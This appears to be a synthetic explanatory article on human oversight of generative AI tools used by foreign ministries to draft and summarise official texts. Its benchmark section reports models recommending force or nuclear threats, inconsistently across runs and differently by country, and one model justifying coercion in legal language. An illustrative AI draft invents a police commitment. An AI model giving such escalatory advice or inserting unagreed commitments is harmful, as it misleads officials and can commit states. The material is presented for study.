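# Human Oversight of Generative AI in Diplomatic and Government Drafting and Summarisation

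## Official documents, AI writing tools and human oversight

The generative AI tools that governments have bought or built for office work are large language models, programs that produce new text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Foreign ministries and other departments now give these tools to their staff, mostly for drafting routine messages and condensing long documents. Because a government text, unlike an ordinary office email, can commit a state, ministries pair the tools with human oversight, meaning arrangements by which a named official can understand, change, reject and answer for what the AI produced.

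### The documents and their clearance

Most official writing in a foreign ministry takes one of a few forms.

| Document | Who writes it and who reads it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | An embassy writes to its ministry, or the ministry to its posts abroad; other offices read copies | Reports a conversation or event, or gives an instruction |
| Note verbale | A ministry writes to a foreign embassy, or the reverse | Makes a formal request, notification or protest, in the third person |
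| Briefing note | Staff write for a minister or senior official | Gives background, options and often a recommendation before a meeting or decision |
| Ministerial letter | Staff write for the minister's signature; a legislator, citizen or foreign counterpart reads it | Answers or raises a matter in the minister's own name |
| Talking points | Staff write for whoever will speak | Supplies lines to say aloud |
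| Parliamentary answer | Staff write for the minister; legislators and the press hear it | States the government's position on the record |
| Joint statement | Two or more governments write it together, usually for the public | Records what they agreed, in words that each has accepted |

State Department staff produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, or about 2.3 million in the year, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. The fund, which is part of the US government, paid for the department's AI tools. An error in a cable stays inside one government, where a colleague who knows the country may catch it, but an error in a note verbale goes straight into another state's files as part of the sender's official position. The two sides negotiating a joint statement may have argued for days over a single verb, so replacing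 it with a smoother synonym can change the substance.

Few of these texts can be sent on the drafter's authority alone. Clearance is the chain of approvals a government text goes through before it is sent in the state's name. Typically, a desk officer writes a first version and sends it to the offices with a stake in it: the legal adviser, the desk for another country that the text mentions, perhaps the defence or finance ministry. Each can ask for changes or withhold its agreement. A senior official then approves the result, which is often sent in the name of someone more senior. Cables from Washington carry the secretary of state's name, and cables from an embassy carry the ambassador's, whether or not either has read them. Clearance is slow, but it brings knowledge of the law, precedent and recent disputes into the text. The reviewer, the official who checks an AI-written text before anyone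 uses or sends it, may be the drafter, someone in a clearing office, or both in turn.

On 30 October 2026, Japan's Digital Agency, which runs the central government's AI platform, began a trial of a tool that helps officials draft answers to questions in the Diet, the Japanese parliament. *国会答弁の原案、AIが作成支援* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the drafting process based on the agency's documents. After a lawmaker gives notice of a question, officials work out what it asks, check its intent with the lawmaker, look up past answers and supporting papers, and write a draft. The tool helps with each of these steps, suggests likely follow-up questions and flags conflicts with earlier answers. Officials remain responsible for agreeing the draft with the other ministries concerned and settling the final text within their own ministry, before the minister delivers the answer.

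The demand for help comes from officials' late working hours. In a Cabinet Secretariat survey of committee days between 27 February and 7 April 2026, officials on average could not start on the day's last answers until 18:28 and finished the whole set at 1:27 the next morning. The tool can shorten the seven hours in between, although checking its drafts takes back some of the time saved, but it cannot make lawmakers send their questions earlier.

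### How a language model drafts and summarises

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its developer first trains it on a large body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts each token well from the ones before it. The developer then trains it further, on examples of good answers and on ratings of the model's own answers, to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions.

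When an official asks for a draft, the software assembles one long input out of standing instructions, the official's request and any attached documents. From that input the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually from among the likeliest, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the calculation again. For an input *c* and a text of *n* tokens, the probability of the whole text is a product:

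P(w₁, …, wₙ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each token therefore depends on the input and on everything the model has already written. After "The Embassy of Japan presents its", the token "compliments" is close to certain, because thousands of diplomatic notes begin that way. After "The Embassy confirms the visit of", standard wording gives very little indication of which name comes next. The right name has to come from the input, and if the input does not include it, the model may supply one that is only plausible.

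Summarising uses the same procedure. The input contains the long document and a request for a shorter version, and the model writes a likely summary token by token. The basic procedure has no separate step for ranking the document's points by their importance to a particular minister or for comparing the finished summary with its source. Builders can add such steps. Many current models write working notes before they answer, and many government tools first search a store of documents and add the relevant passages to the input. The Japanese tool searches past government answers and Diet minutes and produces several drafts within minutes, according to Jiji Press' *AI App Aids Japan Govt Workers to Draft Parliamentary Answers*. Officials can also choose a style, such as a "policy explanation" mode or a "political judgment" mode.

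A hallucination is a fluent statement by the model that is false or has no support in the source. It might cite a treaty article that does not exist or describe a meeting that never took place. It reads as well as a true statement because the model produces both in the same way. Even when the error rate is low, the chance of at least one error grows with the length of the text. If a brief contains 50 facts and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

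An omission is material that the reader needed from the source but the summary left out. For example, a summary of a 60-page conference report could describe the agreement accurately in every sentence and still mislead the minister by leaving out one state's reservation, recorded in an annex. That summary would score perfectly on faithfulness, the degree to which a summary says only what its source says. A reviewer cannot find the omission by reading the summary alone, however carefully, so someone has to go back to the full report.

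A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. A model with a cutoff in May 2024 has no record of a foreign minister who took office that June, so its draft may address the predecessor unless the input includes the current minister's name. Replacing a model can make the cutoff earlier. When the State Department changed the model behind its chatbot, the cutoff went from June 2025 to May 2024, according to Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*.

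### How many officials use these tools

That chatbot, StateChat, is the best-documented case in diplomacy. The Technology Modernization Fund invested $18.2 million in it, starting in May 2024, according to the fund's *Increasing diplomacy through generative AI*. The US Department of State's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026), a guide for other agencies, describes a basic first version. Each user had one chat thread, which the system deleted after 24 hours. Uploaded documents took hours to process, and the chatbot was not connected to the department's own systems. About 150 people, including cybersecurity staff and keen early users, tested this version over several weeks. The number of testers rose to 8,000 over the next five months of beta testing.

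Security approval for StateChat took about a year. The department sought a high-level authorisation because a lower one would have kept cables and internal reports out of the system, leaving it of little use to diplomats. StateChat handles sensitive but not classified material, according to Nextgov's *State department releases playbook for generative AI*. MeriTalk reported that by June 2026 StateChat had over 62,000 users, at 98% of US diplomatic posts.

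The 98% figure is a share of posts, not of people. The Technology Modernization Fund puts the department's workforce at 80,000, so 62,000 users would be a little over three-quarters of it. That total does not separate daily users from people who tried StateChat once. StateChat is also used for work other than writing. Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the department told staff it would use StateChat to help choose the members of the panels that review promotions.

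Japan's Digital Agency expects about 180,000 employees across all ministries to have access to the generative AI platform Gennai during fiscal year 2026, according to its page *Government AI GENAI*. The tool for drafting Diet answers is one application on the platform, so 180,000 is an upper limit on the number of people who could use it. Far fewer people are known to have shaped the tool: 102 experienced officials from 16 ministries and agencies evaluated it during development, and 39 younger officials attended a three-day workshop in July 2026. About eight in ten of those who answered a survey after trying the prototype wanted to use it, 日本時事新聞 reports, but that is weak evidence that its answers are right. The agency is now testing the tool's usefulness and output quality in live work during the Diet session that opened on 5 October, and plans full service from January 2027.

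Ministers were already using AI-drafted answers before the dedicated tool was available. On 27 May 2026 the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, told the upper house that "this answer was also drafted by Gennai", according to Digital Today.

The evidence is thinner for the United Nations. The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) found that 37 Secretariat entities reported 1,217 digital initiatives. These range from foundational tools to complex applications that include AI, so the total does not show how many are AI writing tools or how many people use them. The UN System Staff College (UNSSC), the UN's training arm, asserts in the opening of a promotional article that most UN staff, if not all, have started using generative AI to some extent. The most specific list of uses comes from outside the UN. Верпета (2026), in *Секретариат ООН уже использует нейросети в своей работе,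 рассказали в МИД РФ*, quotes Kirill Logvinov, a department head at the Russian foreign ministry. By Logvinov's account, the Secretariat uses AI for translation, short summaries of meetings, drafting and editing working papers, first analysis of documents, and searching for information. He prefaced the list with "as far as we know", so it is tentative.

Balakrishnan (2026), in *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore*, described an assistant at the other end of the scale, with only one user. The Singaporean minister had built it about three months earlier from openly available parts. It runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and takes typed or spoken messages over WhatsApp. Its memory holds speeches, transcripts and other material that Balakrishnan selected. The minister finds language models useful for drafting briefs, speeches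 and answers to parliamentary questions, and had Claude, Anthropic's model, write the first draft of that day's presentation. The speech is a satisfied user's account and includes no measurement of errors, but it shows how little equipment such a tool needs. That matters to any ministry that hopes to control AI use by controlling what it buys.

### Three kinds of oversight

A ministry can limit use beforehand, approve each text, or audit afterwards.

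Limits determine which information and tasks may go into the tool. Gennai accepts information only up to the middle of the Japanese government's three confidentiality levels, and each ministry sets its own rules within that limit, according to the Digital Agency's briefing paper *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026). Balakrishnan sets a stricter and simpler limit, entering only material that is already public. Departments also write general rules of conduct, as McMaster (2026) did for the US Interior Department in *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*. Testing before launch is another form of limit, and independent specialists examined StateChat against ten categories of risk before the State Department released it. Limits work even when staff are too tired to check carefully. However, they do not prevent hallucinations in documents that the rules allow, and a system that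 passed general testing can still make mistakes in a particular letter.

When officials approve each text, they read the output and take responsibility for it before it goes anywhere. The Digital Agency makes this the principle for Diet answers. Officials must not adopt a draft as it stands. They must compare it with the supporting papers and check its facts, its wording, and its consistency with earlier answers and government policy. The Washington International Diplomatic Academy's *How to Use Artificial Intelligence in Diplomacy* describes a similar rule at a US embassy press section that uses ChatGPT for speeches and press guidance. Staff there must treat the output as only a first draft and verify every detail. This kind of oversight fits into existing clearance chains. Its weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for evidence against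 it, and a signature is weak evidence that an official read the text closely.

An audit checks documents after they have been sent. An auditor might draw 200 of last quarter's AI-drafted letters at random, compare each with its file, and count the errors that reviewers missed. This cannot recall a note already delivered, but it gives the ministry an error rate, which approval records cannot provide because they don't include missed errors. Auditors need to know which texts the AI drafted and what officials changed, so the ministry has to decide on record-keeping before the first letter goes out. The State Department set up records practices for AI-generated content as part of building its platform.

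### The claim to be tested

How much oversight a text needs depends on what the tools get right. *AI Use Cases for Diplomats* (2026) is by Donald Kilburg, a US Foreign Service officer from 2003 to 2025 who holds a doctorate in experimental psychology. The publisher's announcement, *How AI can build bridges between nations, if diplomats use it wisely*, quotes his central claim that AI systems can draft initial responses to routine diplomatic communications and summarise lengthy policy documents in seconds, but "lack the nuanced understanding of diplomatic protocol and cultural sensitivities that experienced diplomats possess". Kilburg therefore wants embassies to set clear boundaries for AI use, and devotes a chapter to when not to use it.

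The claim has several parts, which need different kinds of evidence. Nobody doubts that the tools are fast. Measurement is needed to show whether a fast summary is faithful and includes everything the reader needs, and whether a draft reply still saves time once an official has corrected it. Tests can also check whether a draft follows protocol (the agreed rules on names, titles, precedence and set formulas in official dealings between states), because a title is either right or wrong. Cultural judgement is harder to score, since two experienced diplomats may disagree about whether a phrase would offend.

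A lack of "understanding" could mean that AI drafts contain more errors of protocol and tact than a diplomat's would, which a trial can check, or that the model has no real grasp of what it writes, however good the draft, which comparing drafts cannot settle. The first reading matters most to an official deciding what to sign. It also matters whom AI is compared with. Kilburg compares it with experienced diplomats, but junior diplomats and policy staff have long done this work, as a Bloomberg column in Mint points out. A tool could fall well short of an ambassador and still make fewer mistakes than the second secretary who would otherwise have written the letter.

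## Which documents and decisions an official should keep

A tool can make fewer mistakes than a second secretary and still be the wrong author for a particular letter, because a mistake that takes half an hour to fix in one document could ruin a negotiation in another. An official therefore has to sort the work before delegating any of it.

### Five questions

Most of the sorting comes down to five questions:

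1. May this material enter this system?
2. Will the recipient read the wording as a commitment?
3. Can someone check the text against a source?
4. How bad would an error be?
5. Could the ministry undo it?

An official should write the document if its source material may not be entered into the system, however good the tool is. If the recipient will read certain wording as a commitment, an official should choose that wording, and the tool can at most draft the text around it. Officials should also write texts that have no source to check against, such as a judgement about what another government really wants. A reviewer can assess such a draft only by whether it sounds right, and language models are very good at producing text that sounds right even when it is wrong.

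Harm and repair settle how much checking a delegated text deserves, and here rough arithmetic helps. Let *T* be the drafting time the tool saves, *C* the time an official spends checking, *p* the chance that an error survives the check, and *H* the cost of that error in the same units. Delegating pays when

T − C > p × H

If the tool saves 20 minutes on a letter, checking takes 5, and one letter in a hundred goes out with an error, delegation saves time overall as long as the average error takes less than 25 hours of work to put right. By this test, an official can delegate a letter where the risk is a wrong room number, but not one that could misstate the government's position on a border, since no amount of work may put that right. Strictly, the error rate should be the extra risk compared with the official's own draft, which could be negative if the official is writing at one in the morning.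 A ministry can only guess at this rate if it never audits its sent letters.

### Six cases

| Task | Harm from an error | Can the ministry undo it? | Source to check against | Does the reader see a commitment? | Material | Who writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting logistics | Usually small | Yes, until the meeting | Calendar and bookings | No | Harmless, except for a minister's movements | The tool, with a quick check |
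| Standard visa note | Delay, some embarrassment | Yes, with a corrected note | Passports and the approved template | Barely | Personal data | The tool or a template, with every field checked |
| Summary of a public report | Depends on who relies on it | Until someone acts on it | The report | Not while it stays internal | Public | The tool, with an official comparing it with the report |
| Ministerial reply | Can be serious | Only in part, because the reply is on record | Earlier answers, if the position is settled | Yes | Often a citizen's personal details | The official sets the position and the tool drafts around it |
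| Condolence letter | Lasting offence | No | Only the name, title and basic facts | Sometimes | Rarely secret | The official |
| Negotiating position | Very serious | Rarely | None | Yes, once the other side hears it | Among the most sensitive a ministry holds | The official |

An agenda with a room number is trivial, but an itinerary that shows where a minister will be at 9:40 on Thursday is a security document. The visa note is so standardised that a template with blanks may work better than a language model, because a template cannot alter the words around the blanks.

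Ministerial replies need to be treated as two separate cases. When the government has answered the same question before, its earlier answer is a source, and the task is similar to the visa note. When it hasn't, whoever writes the first draft is making policy, even if nobody in the office thinks of it that way. For example, a paragraph could naturally end with "we have no plans to", "we are considering" or "we will consider", but these mean different things to a legislator.

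A condolence letter may be only a hundred words long, so drafting it with AI saves very little time. The recipient mostly wants evidence that someone paid attention, which a delegated letter lacks. The wording can also express a policy position, as when an official mourns the victims of an "attack" rather than an "explosion". What counts as warm or cold also varies between cultures.

Officials should decide the negotiating position, including which concession to make, because every reason in the table applies to it. A tool could still list objections to a proposed concession if it runs in a system cleared for the material.

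### When the wording is the policy

Summarising a public report seems to be the safest of these jobs after logistics, unless the report contains diplomatic language. Diplomats choose verbs to show different levels of approval or commitment. A body that "took note of" a report has acknowledged it without committing to anything, while one that "welcomed" it has approved of it, and one that "condemned" an act has assigned blame. The United Nations' *Editorial Manual* lists taking note of reports among routine matters, alongside elections and the dates of meetings.

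The ranking is not clear from the words themselves. UNITAR, the UN's training and research institute, gives drafters an alphabetical list that includes "Takes note", "Welcomes" and "Strongly condemns" without ranking them. Officials learn the order from practice. Guidance from the United Nations (2018) quotes a resolution on the work of its trade-law commission in which one paragraph uses several grades. The resolution "welcomes" the commission's initiatives but only "takes note with interest" of a comprehensive approach.

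The object of the verb matters too. In November 1967, Syria's delegate to the UN Security Council quoted a resolution from the year before, in which the Council "deplores" the loss of life from an Israeli military action and "censures" Israel for the action. The Council used the first verb to express regret about an event and the second to blame a government. A summary saying that the Council "criticised the loss of life" would read smoothly but lose that distinction. A model could also swap "acknowledged", "noted" and "welcomed" in a paraphrase because their ordinary meanings are close, and a reader without the original would have no reason to object.

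Negotiators sometimes leave a text unclear on purpose so that governments that disagree can all accept it. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity. In the best-known case, the ambiguity depends on the word "the".

In June 1967 Israel captured Sinai, Gaza, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. Five months later the UN Security Council's *Resolution 242* (1967) affirmed that peace should include withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text has no article before "territories", so it could mean all of them or some of them.

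The delegates knew this when they voted. The Security Council's record shows that before the vote, India's delegate said India understood the draft to require withdrawal from "all the territories", and listed them. Lord Caradon, the British sponsor, answered that adding or removing anything would destroy the draft's balance, and that each delegation spoke only for itself on how to interpret it. The Council then adopted the draft unanimously. Afterwards Abba Eban, for Israel, replied to India that "the important words in most languages are short words", and that negotiators had discussed the missing specifications at length and left them out deliberately.

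The French text of Resolution 242 includes the definite article. Its withdrawal clause, as printed in Fanack's *UNSC Resolution 242 November 22 1967*, reads "des territoires occupés lors du récent conflit", where "des" combines "de" (from) and "les" (the). French for "from territories", with the extent left open, would normally be "de territoires". According to Palquest, an online encyclopedia of the Palestine question, those who reject the reading that Israel may keep some of the land often cite the French version. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state at the time, later recalled that the US had wanted the point left "a little vague" but had never contemplated any significant grant of territory to Israel.

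An AI tool can change the meaning of a clause like this in several ways. Asked to polish the English, it may insert "the", because most English sentences of this kind have one. It may shorten the resolution to "Israel must withdraw from the occupied territories". It may also translate the French text accurately when it should have used the English one. All three versions are fluent and would pass a quick check, but each takes a side in a dispute that is nearly sixty years old.

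In the UN Security Council's German text, the UN's translators put the article in brackets, "(den)", and added a footnote giving the English and French wordings side by side. They did not know which reading was right, and it wasn't their job to decide, so they took care to leave the disagreement visible.

A ministry can get some of the same protection with little effort by requiring drafters to quote any agreed clause verbatim and using an ordinary text-comparison program to confirm that the words match. The program does this more reliably than a tired reader or a language model. Officials can also choose the operative verbs themselves and tell the tool not to change them. These measures don't help if the drafter doesn't know that a phrase is sensitive, which is one reason the desk that negotiated a text reviews it during clearance.

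### The models' own leanings

If an official asks a model for a reply to a protest without specifying how firm it should be, the reply's firmness will come from the training data and the developer's adjustments, neither of which the ministry chose.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such leanings in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Specialists wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, with unnamed states in the main roles. In one, Actor A has declared a border treaty with Actor B void and wants the natural resources in the disputed area. The model has to recommend either accepting the old border or moving troops in. The team replaced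 the unnamed states with real countries to produce 66,473 questions, which they gave to seven models from 2024.

In the escalation scenarios with two options, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force more than half the time when advising the United States or the United Kingdom. No model did so when advising China, India or Russia. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave milder advice. When the scenarios included a third option, threatening force, Gemini mostly recommended the threat and no longer stood out as escalatory. In the cooperation scenarios, every model recommended cooperating more than 75% of the time for all five countries. Differences between models were statistically significant only on escalation.

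The conference version of *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) added DeepSeek V3, which was among the more escalatory models. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that France also received more escalatory advice than China and Russia did.

The benchmark has no right answers and no human diplomats for comparison, so it shows that the models differ but not which of them is wrong. All of its questions were in English. The models are now old, so a later test matters.

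*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It varied the countries and framing in 151 nuclear policy scenarios to make 9,514 prompts, and ran each prompt five times. This time the United States got the most restrained advice on escalation. Averaged over the models, about 10% of answers recommended that the United States threaten or use nuclear weapons, against 31% for North Korea. The two tests don't show a trend, because the subject and the options changed as well as the models. They do suggest that a ministry cannot learn one correction ("it's too hawkish for us") and keep applying it to new models or topics. Some of the differences between countries may be sensible, since their nuclear doctrines differ.

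The later test also found that the models were often inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of these prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the options each time, which may explain some of the inconsistency, though they found that the order had only modest effects. Two desk officers who ask the same tool the same question could easily get different advice.

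Multiple-choice tests make models look blunter than they would be in a draft. In a small rerun, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" and let the models propose an alternative. On arms control, the models chose that option in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed conditional cooperation, roughly as a diplomat would have done.

Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, came closer to testing drafting. They used 722 Security Council records and four older or smaller models, and defined bias as the gap between how a model portrays a country and how that country actually behaves. In one of five tests, the models wrote neutral headlines about failed draft resolutions. The researchers then measured whether each headline more closely resembled headlines written to make a given country look supportive or obstructive.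 All four models' neutral headlines leaned against Russia and in favour of France, but the average shifts were tiny, within about 0.04 of zero on a similarity score.

The effects were much bigger when the researchers forced the models to make a judgement. They told the models that a veto had blocked resolutions the Council had in fact adopted, and asked which country had cast it. Mistral's model named Russia about nine times in ten, while GPT-4o-mini named the United States most often.

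The results of the tests that ranked countries look worst for China, but they depend on a debatable measure of cooperation. Choi and colleagues gave each state half a point for a yes vote, nothing for an abstention and minus one for a no, then adjusted for who had proposed each text. A state that abstains where others vote no therefore appears cooperative. On this scale China ranks first of the five permanent members on international law, which other governments would dispute. When the models had to predict actual votes, three of the four overestimated China's support.

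A reviewer who looks for an aggressive tone may miss a forceful recommendation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a simulated dispute over Greenland and found that all of them escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion. In one run, Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, justified coercive moves in careful legal and institutional language, without inventing a pretext. This was only one run in a simulation, but such language would be unlikely to stand out in a ministry, where people expect careful legal wording.

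When asking for a draft, an official can keep control of the position mainly by stating it in the request. "Reply to the embassy's protest" leaves the position open, while "Reject the claim in paragraph 2, offer a meeting next week, and do not mention the fishing licences" leaves much less for the model to fill in. An official who can't write instructions this specific hasn't yet settled on a position, and should do so before asking for a draft.

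### Splitting the work into parts

These studies barely cover letters and summaries, and few others do. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, a July 2026 paper from Harvard's Kennedy School, Pozniak and Sania tried to count the existing research. They screened 79,954 records published between 2018 and April 2026, nearly all by title and abstract. Keyword matching and ranking narrowed these to 1,370 candidates, which they sorted with the help of language models. Twelve relevant papers remained, about 0.015% of the total.

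Seven of the twelve papers use strategy games such as Diplomacy and Civilization as stand-ins for statecraft. The other five address statecraft directly, through subjects such as wargames, military decision support and territorial disputes, but none of their titles mentions drafting or summarising.

The count of five direct studies is probably too low. Pozniak and Sania leave out the 2025 foreign-policy benchmark, although they cite it elsewhere. They also acknowledge that governments and suppliers may hold classified tests that a search of public papers would not find. Even if the true number were five times higher, a ministry looking for published evidence on its own kind of work would find very little.

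Their proposal is to stop asking whether a model is good at foreign policy. Researchers should start from the work that officials do, cut it into tasks small enough to test, and leave people to put the results together. They suggest one task for each stage of the work:

| Stage | Task for the tool | What a test would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Map the actors, their interests and their constraints | Gaps, traceable sources, honest marking of uncertainty |
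| Analysis | Spot signs of escalation | False alarms, lost caveats, resistance to deception |
| Strategy | List policy options | Trade-offs, legality, peaceful alternatives |
| Execution | Review draft language | Accurate citations, handling of ambiguity, tracking of obligations |
| Monitoring | Track compliance with an agreement | Conflicting sources, consistency over time |

Reviewing draft language is the task closest to a ministry's daily work. It reverses the usual arrangement, because the official writes and the tool flags clauses, caveats and obligations for a person to check. Given UN Security Council Resolution 242, a good tool would point out that the English and French texts differ over a definite article and refer the difference to an official without trying to resolve it. A tester could score this on a few hundred old texts whose problems are already known.

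The weak point is combining the parts of a brief into a recommendation. A brief can contain a sound map of the actors, an accurate risk assessment and a full list of options and still recommend something foolish, because the judgement lies in weighing them. Testing the parts separately won't catch this. Pozniak and Sania partly address the problem by asking for comparisons between people alone, models alone and the two working together, which would at least show whether the finished brief is any better than what the ministry had before.

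### What official rules allow

Governments' rules on sensitive data differ widely, mainly because they cover different systems. In 2023, when staff were mostly trying out public chatbots, the UK government told civil servants never to enter into them anything classified or sensitive, or anything that revealed the government's intentions. The same year, the European Commission told its staff to enter only information that was already public, and no personal data. It also barred them from copying a public chatbot's output directly into public documents, especially legally binding ones.

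Systems that governments run for their own staff, such as StateChat and Gennai, can accept more material, but both still exclude the most secret material.

Whether a document is safe to give to an AI depends on the tool. A diplomat may put an embassy report into StateChat but may not put the same report into a free chatbot on their phone. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) explains that such caution is needed because a provider may store what users enter or train future systems on it.

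The UK's phrase about intentions covers information that carries no classification marking. An official who types "How would they react if we dropped our demand for inspections?" reveals the most valuable fact in the file, that the government is considering a concession, without attaching a document. Staff who check only the markings on their attachments will miss disclosures like this in their own messages.

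Permission to enter data into an AI system also doesn't determine which decisions officials should hand over to it. For example, the State Department planned to use StateChat in choosing promotion panels. The personnel data may have been acceptable for the system, but data rules don't cover whether a chatbot should help choose the people who judge diplomats' careers.

The CRAFT principles, proposed by researchers at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, are broader rules for policy work. The letters stand for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Control means that institutions choose their model, data and infrastructure deliberately and can still do the work without them. Rigour means treating output as unverified until someone has compared it with the original sources. Accountability means that a named person answers for each decision the model contributed to. Fairness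 means that officials work out whom the training data under-represents and look for those views elsewhere. Transparency means disclosing more when the model contributed substance than when it tidied the grammar.

Fourie and colleagues follow the last of their five principles by disclosing that a model helped to gather and synthesise their material and wrote the first draft of their summary table. They based the principles on a webinar and a reading of the literature, and no trial has tested them. The principles also give no thresholds, so an official can follow all five and still not know whether to delegate a task such as writing a condolence letter.

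### How much more to delegate

Some people would hand over far more to AI than the six cases allow. Researchers at CSIS, the think tank that found the biases, conclude in *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* that the future lies in learning to work alongside AI agents. They want governments to test models routinely before deployment and then use them in strategy and statecraft. According to WBHM's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, the UK is already working on AI that helps plan negotiation scenarios, a task that a cautious official would keep. Benjamin Jensen, who led the benchmark work, told the broadcaster that putting such ideas into practice was still in its infancy.

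The case against reserving work for officials is strong. Officials who write parliamentary answers after midnight do not judge every line carefully, and reserving work for people is no safeguard if they are exhausted. Models have also improved greatly since 2024, so a list of reserved tasks based on the failings of GPT-4o would already be out of date.

Better models will shorten the list unevenly. They should make fewer factual mistakes, which lowers *p* and lets officials delegate more of the checkable work. But a more capable model still has no authority to decide what a government is willing to promise. It can use the government's position only if someone enters it, and the ministry may not allow that for the most sensitive positions. Ministries are likely to use the tool for more ministerial replies on settled policy, but an official should still choose between "welcomed" and "took note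 of" in a text that nobody has agreed yet.

The opposing fear is that officials will lose the judgement they are supposed to apply. Fourie and colleagues warn of deskilling, in which people who rely on a model to gather information, analyse it and draft text become worse at doing these tasks themselves. They also warn of dependency on systems whose terms the supplier can change without notice. They report no measurements of either risk from a government office.

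Delegating drafting to AI could plausibly weaken officials' judgement in a foreign ministry. Officials often discover that a policy makes no sense while writing a reply, and a fluent AI draft can hide the problem. Junior diplomats also learn which words matter by writing routine notes. Judging the delegation of visa notes only by the time it saves now ignores the loss of this training. Ambassadors decades from now will have to notice a missing article in a draft late at night, and may never have written a note themselves.

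A ministry can account for the practice staff lose by using an AI tool if it treats some drafting as training. New staff might write their own notes for the first six months and compare them with the tool's version only afterwards. The whole desk might also work without the tool for a few days each year, both for practice and to check that staff can still do the work themselves.

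## Drafting routine official messages

Most of the notes that a desk drafts with a generative AI tool are routine, such as a change of date, a visa request or an answer about parking. An official prepares each one in five steps: stating the purpose, recipient and position; supplying an approved precedent and the facts; generating a draft; editing it; and sending it for clearance. The first two steps take a few minutes and largely determine how much editing the draft will need.

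### From instruction to clearance

Take an invented case. The embassy of Belmar asks the foreign ministry of Arden to reserve six parking spaces on Quay Street for its national day reception. The city can spare four. The ministry sent a similar note the year before, when police officers helped guests to park. A desk officer attaches that note to this instruction:

> Draft a note verbale from the Ministry to the Embassy of Belmar, answering its Note 14 of 8 February 2027. The Embassy wants six parking spaces on Quay Street for its reception on 12 March 2027. We agree to four, from 16:00 to 22:00. The Embassy must send us the registration numbers by 5 March. Do not mention the police or promise anything for future years. Follow the attached 2026 note for form only, and take the facts from this message. If a fact is missing, write MISSING.

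The instruction states the position, including two things the note must leave out. The last sentence gives the model an alternative to inventing a plausible detail, but the model may still invent one.

Specific wording helps in ordinary offices too. Staff at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions told interviewers that vague prompts could return irrelevant or invented material and that clear ones worked better (*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, 2026). *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people taught themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. Skill in eliciting, filtering and verifying the model's output predicted who gained from it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked that skill gained little or even did worse. Giving participants a conceptual map narrowed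 the spread of results, and a ministry could try to do the same with a standard instruction form that has a blank for each item.

Suppose the tool returns this:

> The Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents its compliments to the Embassy of Belmar and, with reference to the Embassy's Note 14 of 8 February 2027, is pleased to grant the request for reserved parking on Quay Street for the national day reception on Thursday 12 March 2027. Four spaces will be available from 16:00 to 22:00. The Ministry would be grateful to receive the registration numbers at the Embassy's earliest convenience. As in previous years, police officers will assist guests on arrival. The Ministry avails itself of this opportunity to renew to the Embassy the assurances of its highest consideration.

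This invented draft reads well, and its opening and closing formulas are correct. A current model may well get such a short note right, but this one has four errors.

| The draft | The official's correction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "is pleased to grant the request" | "is able to reserve four of the six spaces requested" | The ministry agreed to only part of the request |
| "Thursday 12 March 2027" | "Friday 12 March 2027" | The weekday comes from the 2026 note |
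| "at the Embassy's earliest convenience" | "by 5 March 2027" | The draft lost the deadline |
| "As in previous years, police officers will assist guests" | Deleted | Nobody has agreed to this, and the instruction ruled it out |

The sentence about the police could do the most harm. It commits another authority's staff, and "as in previous years" presents a one-off courtesy as an established practice, which the embassy can cite next time.

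Two of the errors came from the precedent. An approved note is the best guide to form that an official can supply, but attaching it also gives the model last year's facts, which may carry over into the draft. Blanking out the old dates, numbers and arrangements first removes most of that risk. The official then checks the draft against the embassy's note and the city's reply, because the draft may repeat a mistake in the instruction.

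The desk officer sends the corrected note for clearance with the embassy's request attached. The city's traffic office confirms the four spaces, the protocol department checks the form, and an authorised official approves the note. If the city now offers five spaces, the desk officer should change that one number by hand, because a fresh draft from the tool could alter sentences that the other offices have already approved.

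### What the government trials measured

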